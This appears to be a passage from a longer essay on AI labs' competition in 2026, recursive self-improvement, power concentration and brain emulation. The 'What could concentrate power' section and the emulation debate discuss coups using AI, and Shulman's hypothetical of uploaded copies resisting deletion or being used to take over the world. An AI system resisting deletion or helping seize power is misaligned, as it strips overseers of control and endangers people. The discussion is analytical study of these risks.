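So far, the leading AI companies look much as Hanson would expect. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was second with 57. The next day Google took the lead with 59, as Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). By 18 November, OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead again and Google was third with 61.

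Google had recently been well behind. On an earlier version of the index, its previous large model scored 30, and *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), also by Artificial Analysis, put that model's September successor at 53, level with GPT-6 Astra.

Competition also limits what the leaders can charge, as one would expect from Tegmark's argument. This makes it hard for any of them to double their money every eight hours. In July, Artificial Analysis found that two models scored within three points of Claude Fable 5 at roughly a third of its cost per task. In November, it found that Gemini 4 Neon was about as good at coding as Claude Fable 5.2 for less than half the cost.

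Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a little further behind. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January on a combined measure of capability. Epoch AI had earlier estimated three months. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months.

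How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October to consist mostly of tests with private questions or answers, the gap between the best of each grew from 3 points to 12. Perhaps open models had done well on the old tests partly because the questions were public.

Public rankings could also miss the most important lead. Chan and colleagues point out that companies first use their research AI internally, where outsiders can't see it. A company that kept its best system to itself, as the Omegas did, might be much further ahead than anyone else knew.

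Ord argues that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap in capability between a leading AI and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The gap can widen even if the rival stays the same number of months behind, because each month contains more progress. If research sped up tenfold, as in Chan and colleagues' projection, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace.

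The generation time Ord describes limits this effect. If each round of improvement takes three months and doubles capability, a four-month lead amounts to one or two rounds, so the leader is two to four times as capable. The enormous lead produced by weekly doublings would require much shorter rounds. Ord also told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

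In *Parker Whitfill's quick takes*, the economist Parker Whitfill writes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that recursive self-improvement could lock in the American lead over China. Whitfill is sceptical because an intelligence explosion magnifies whatever lead exists when it starts, and it is hard to know who will be ahead then if the top companies keep changing places every few weeks.

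### What could concentrate power

Courts, parliaments, rival companies and foreign states can restrain someone who tries to seize power. Chan and colleagues argue that such checks work only while no actor can vastly outthink and outperform the others. A state might use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. Rivals who saw this coming might threaten it or attack first. People with secret access to the best systems might use them to win over key officials. Once AI does much of a government's work, a would-be dictator needs fewer people to cooperate.

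They also give reasons why this might not happen. AI could become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it does in general, which would give everyone else time to respond. New technology might still have to wait for experiments, specialised materials and regulators. The spread of AI to many countries and companies could preserve the checks on power, though it would also give criminals better tools. A lead in purely defensive technology could make the world more stable.

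Whether one actor or many would end up in control depends a lot on which parts of AI development the machines take over. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper for the research group Forethought, compares an explosion driven by software alone with ones that also need better chips or more chip factories.

| Type of explosion | What AI automates | Longest delay | Who has power over it |
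|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Months, to train a new model | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms, mostly in the United States |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip research | Many months, to make a stock of new chips | Also chip suppliers in places such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Full-stack | All of this, plus building and running chip factories | Years, to build a factory | Also owners of mines, power plants and other industry, including in China and the Gulf states |

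This is a second reason to link speed with concentrated power, besides rivals having too little time to copy the leader. In a software explosion, the leader already owns nearly everything it needs, but if progress requires new chips, it depends on suppliers, who can bargain or refuse to sell. Davidson and colleagues think one country or even one company could pull far ahead in a software explosion, and they warn that the people running the leading project might then use AI to stage a coup.

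They are also least sure about the software loop. Leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war, they put the chance that progress would keep accelerating at about 50% for software alone, 75% with chip research added and 90% with chip production as well. They call these numbers very rough.

A full-stack explosion would spread power most widely, but not necessarily to democracies. Davidson and colleagues think it might give authoritarian governments an advantage, because some of them can expand industry quickly and make their people save more.

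Power could also be concentrated only temporarily. In a scenario that they find fairly plausible, better software has the same effect as a thousandfold increase in computing power, and then the software gains slow down. The leader would be far ahead, but to go much further it would need new chips, and so the cooperation of the countries that make them.

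## Could cyborgs or uploaded minds come first?

So far the question has been about machines that engineers design, but superintelligence might also start with a person. A cyborg, short for "cybernetic organism", is a human body with technological enhancements. An upload is a human mind running as software. Tegmark puts both on one scale, with uploads at the far end, where the software is the only part of the human left. At the near end are eyeglasses, hearing aids, pacemakers and artificial limbs. (His wife teases him about his attachment to his laptop.)

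Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, expects people to move steadily along this scale. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that tiny robots and other devices would replace the digestive and hormone systems, the blood and the heart by the early 2030s. The skeleton, skin, brain and the rest of the body would follow over the next two decades. The early 2030s are now about five years away, and doctors still can't replace a patient's blood or digestive system with machinery.

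In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec proposed leaving the body behind. He argued that better genes wouldn't be enough because DNA can only build bodies out of proteins, so a genetically engineered superhuman would be "just a second-rate kind of robot". An uploaded mind could live in a virtual world or control a robot that walks, swims or flies, and it wouldn't have to die. Moravec thought a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it "staring stupidly at ultra-intelligent machines" whose discoveries they couldn't follow. This gives people a motive to upload once such machines exist, but it doesn't suggest that uploads will come first.

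Brain implants are the closest existing technology to Kurzweil's later stages, and so far they are mainly used in medicine. Deep brain stimulation reduces tremor in people with Parkinson's disease. In trials, electrodes in the brain have let paralysed people move a cursor, type or speak through a computer. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubts that healthy people would gain much from implants, since a computer outside the body offers most of the same benefits at less risk. A cyborg also keeps a biological brain, which nobody knows how to copy or greatly speed up, so it seems unlikely to set off an intelligence explosion.

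### How to make an upload

Nobody has uploaded a person, but Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe the work it would take:

1. **Record the living brain.** Researchers measure the activity of individual neurons with electrodes, or with fluorescent molecules that change brightness when a cell is active. They also switch neurons on and off to find out which ones affect which.
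2. **Map the dead brain.** They preserve it chemically, cut it into slices often just tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram of the neurons and the synapses that connect them.
3. **Build a model and run it.** Programmers write equations for the neurons and synapses, adjust them until the model's activity matches the recordings, and connect the model to a robot or a simulated body.

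The second step destroys the brain, so this method would produce a copy of someone who had died.

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation from a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary. An emulation would reproduce the processes inside the brain, so it would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

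### Why one upload might be enough

Tegmark credits Bostrom with the argument for how uploads could start an intelligence explosion. Suppose a leading AI developer earns $100 an hour, and a company can run an uploaded copy of that developer for $10 an hour. The budget for 1,000 developers then pays for 10,000 copies. If each copy also thinks a hundred times faster, it does a year's work in less than four days. The copies design better computers and software, which make the next copies cheaper.

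The same argument applies to any AI that can do the developer's job. The special attraction of an upload is that its makers wouldn't need to know how intelligence works, as long as they could copy the brain's parts accurately.

Robin Hanson described a society of uploads, which he calls "ems", in *The Age of Em* (2016). He expected them to come first largely because progress in ordinary AI looked slow. When he asked AI researchers how far their own fields had come in twenty years, they typically said 5–10% of the way to human ability. At that pace, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries, an estimate that now looks badly wrong.

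In his 2008 post "Emulations Go Foom", reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), Hanson considers the race to emulate a brain, assuming that no other human-level AI exists. He doubts that anyone could raise a trillion dollars for a project with a 1% chance of success, but thinks dozens of groups would try if it cost less than a billion. Once one succeeded, funding would surge. Hanson can't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he expects the closest rival to be at most about a year behind. Making emulations cheap would then take thousands of small improvements, and news of these would leak. He therefore expects many competing owners, and thinks the leading nation might at most dominate the world as much as Britain once did.

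Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, thought Hanson underestimated what the leader could do with its head start. Once an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, the project can put its emulations to work on improving emulations. Shulman writes s for the researcher-years already spent on this, h for the amount of hardware, and e for the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run:

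ds/dt = h × e

Here e rises as s rises, because research makes emulations more efficient. If e is proportional to s, the stock of research doubles at regular intervals, and ten times as much hardware makes the interval ten times shorter. A project that had been doubling its research every year would then double it about every five weeks. Shulman thinks a government would probably take over such a project and could give it a large share of the country's data centres. But if e rises much more slowly than s, growth becomes very slow, and nobody knows how e would change with s.

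Hanson replied that using cheap engineers still costs their owner the rent that other firms would pay for them. Shulman answered that the owner would earn more by keeping the technology secret for a while and improving it.

Shulman and Hanson also disagreed about the loyalty of uploaded copies. Shulman pointed out that copies of one carefully chosen person would begin with the same aims, and that the project could test them and restore saved versions if their values changed. Hanson thought early copies wouldn't cooperate well enough, since even twins fight and ideologues split into factions.

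Shulman's best objection is about emulations that lose their jobs. In Hanson's economy, as in Bostrom's multipolar world, wages fall to roughly the cost of running a copy. Shulman imagines millions of copies of a programmer called Alice in one data centre. A new programming language replaces the one they know, copies of Bob learn it, and the Alices can no longer pay for their hardware. If they resist deletion, the human owners may well lose their property. If they accept it, they are so obedient that a government could use emulations like them to take over the world. Hanson could answer that people often obey the law without being willing to join a coup, but few people would obey a law that required them and millions of people just like them to die.

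### An economy that doubles every month

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that the emulation economy would double every month, which would make it about 4,000 times larger after a year. In a 2016 review on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan called this the book's "single craziest claim" and quoted Hanson's two arguments for it.

The first is about how fast machines can make machines. Some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in about five weeks. The second is a historical pattern. Farming economies grew much faster than foraging economies, and industrial economies grew much faster than farming ones. If the next jump is of a similar size, the economy will take between a week and a month to double.

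Caplan replied that zoning rules, scarce resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would slow growth long before that. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's annual growth rate. He is right that a printer's copying time is a poor guide to a whole economy, and two earlier jumps are very little to extrapolate from. But his guess seems too low for a world where companies can copy skilled workers in minutes, and he offers little support for it beyond a general distrust of fantastic claims.

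Caplan also doubted Hanson's hope that humans could live safely as wealthy retirees. Emulations would think so fast that about a hundred of their generations could pass in one human year. If each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance of a seizure within that year would be about 40%. Caplan doesn't expect this to happen, because he thinks companies would copy the most docile workers they could find. But a would-be dictator also needs docile workers, so copying them would make Shulman's worry worse.

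### Aircraft and mechanical birds

Tegmark thinks engineers will find a simpler route to human-level AI than copying the brain, and in 2017 he reported that most AI researchers and neuroscientists agreed. Evolution could only produce designs that assemble, repair and reproduce themselves, and it favoured those that save energy because food was scarce. The brain runs on about twelve watts, but the builders of a thinking machine can use more electricity.

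Tegmark's wife, Meia, likes to point out that aviation didn't start with mechanical birds. By his account, engineers only worked out how to build one in 2011, over a hundred years after people began flying aeroplanes. Aircraft makers kept using fixed wings, even though flapping ones use less energy.

The analogy doesn't fit uploads well, because people who build a mechanical bird have to understand flight, while uploading is meant to copy a mind without understanding it. Scanning a dead bird and copying it feather by feather would be a closer comparison. Yudkowsky used this idea against Hanson in 2008. He accepted the idea of a "whole-bird emulation" but thought it a much stronger claim that someone could make one thousands of times more efficient without knowing how it worked. Anyone who could do that to an upload could also make it smarter.

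Tegmark's conclusion has held up anyway, partly for a reason he didn't give. Building AI, like copying a brain, turned out not to require a theory of intelligence. AI companies trained large networks of very simplified artificial neurons until the networks worked, and the companies still don't understand well how they work.

The analogy also can't show how long either route would take. Tegmark concedes that if computer engineering fails to produce AGI "for centuries", uploading is more likely to come first.

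### Brain emulation in 2026

According to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, the largest brain map to date covers a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. Google and the Janelia research campus published it with other collaborators in September 2026. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that it includes all 166,000 neurons. The FlyWire consortium's earlier map of a female fly's brain has 139,255. The human brain has about 86 billion, roughly half a million times as many as the male fly.

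The other figures in this table on wiring and activity come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a tiny worm | 302 | All, in about ten animals | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain photographed, tracing under way | About 80% |
| Fruit fly | 166,000 | All | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million |
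| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Tiny areas, in hospital patients |

Researchers have also run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but these used greatly simplified neurons and did not copy a real person's wiring, so they were more a test of the computers than a reproduction of a mind.

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. Its video shows a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off itself and then eats. The company's explanation, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a brain model with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Every 15 milliseconds, the software feeds the model simulated taste and touch, reads the activity of a few of the neurons that send commands to the body, and turns this into instructions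 such as "turn" or "walk faster". A real fly has over 1,000 of these command neurons.

A separate program, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs. Eon's team chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body, and what the fly sees barely influences what it does. Learning and hormonal changes are largely missing. The walking, at least, is a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense, because it matches a fly's movements without reproducing what causes them.

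The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that, two weeks after the announcement, other researchers got a network based on a worm's wiring to control a virtual fly's body. Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence that the brain model is right.

The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault puts it more bluntly in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026): "We have not uploaded flies." He wrote this after hobbyists used the new map to make fly brains "play" video games. The creator of one demonstration said it had learned a single music track and couldn't handle others.

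Mineault explains that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of each cell. The brain model that Eon started from fills these gaps by treating all neurons as identical and multiplying every synapse count by the same constant. Remarkably, it still reproduces parts of feeding and grooming. This approach may work much less well in people, because much of a fly's behaviour comes from wiring that is similar from fly to fly, while the mammalian cortex depends far more on learning.

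Researchers could fill in the missing values by recording from the same brain that they map, but Zanichelli and colleagues think recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. The alternative is to work out how a neuron behaves from its structure and molecules, which nobody can yet do reliably. Researchers also don't know how much detail an emulation needs, such as whether it must include hormones or the brain's non-neuronal cells.

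Mapping a brain would also be expensive. Mapping one neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion. That is close to the low end of a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* gives that estimate as $200–300 million for imaging plus $7–21 billion for checking the tracing. A human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, far above the price at which Hanson expected investors to take an interest. Storing the images would take at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes, before compression.

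The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human brain emulation "likely a few decades away". The most advanced brain emulation so far is a partial model of a fly, while ordinary AI can already complete some software tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours.

But AI may shorten the wait for uploads. Mapping has become cheaper largely because tracing software has improved, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that with the newest methods, checking costs about as much as imaging. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the Wellcome estimate would fall to roughly half a billion dollars. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so even a modest number of AIs that can do this research could greatly enlarge the field.
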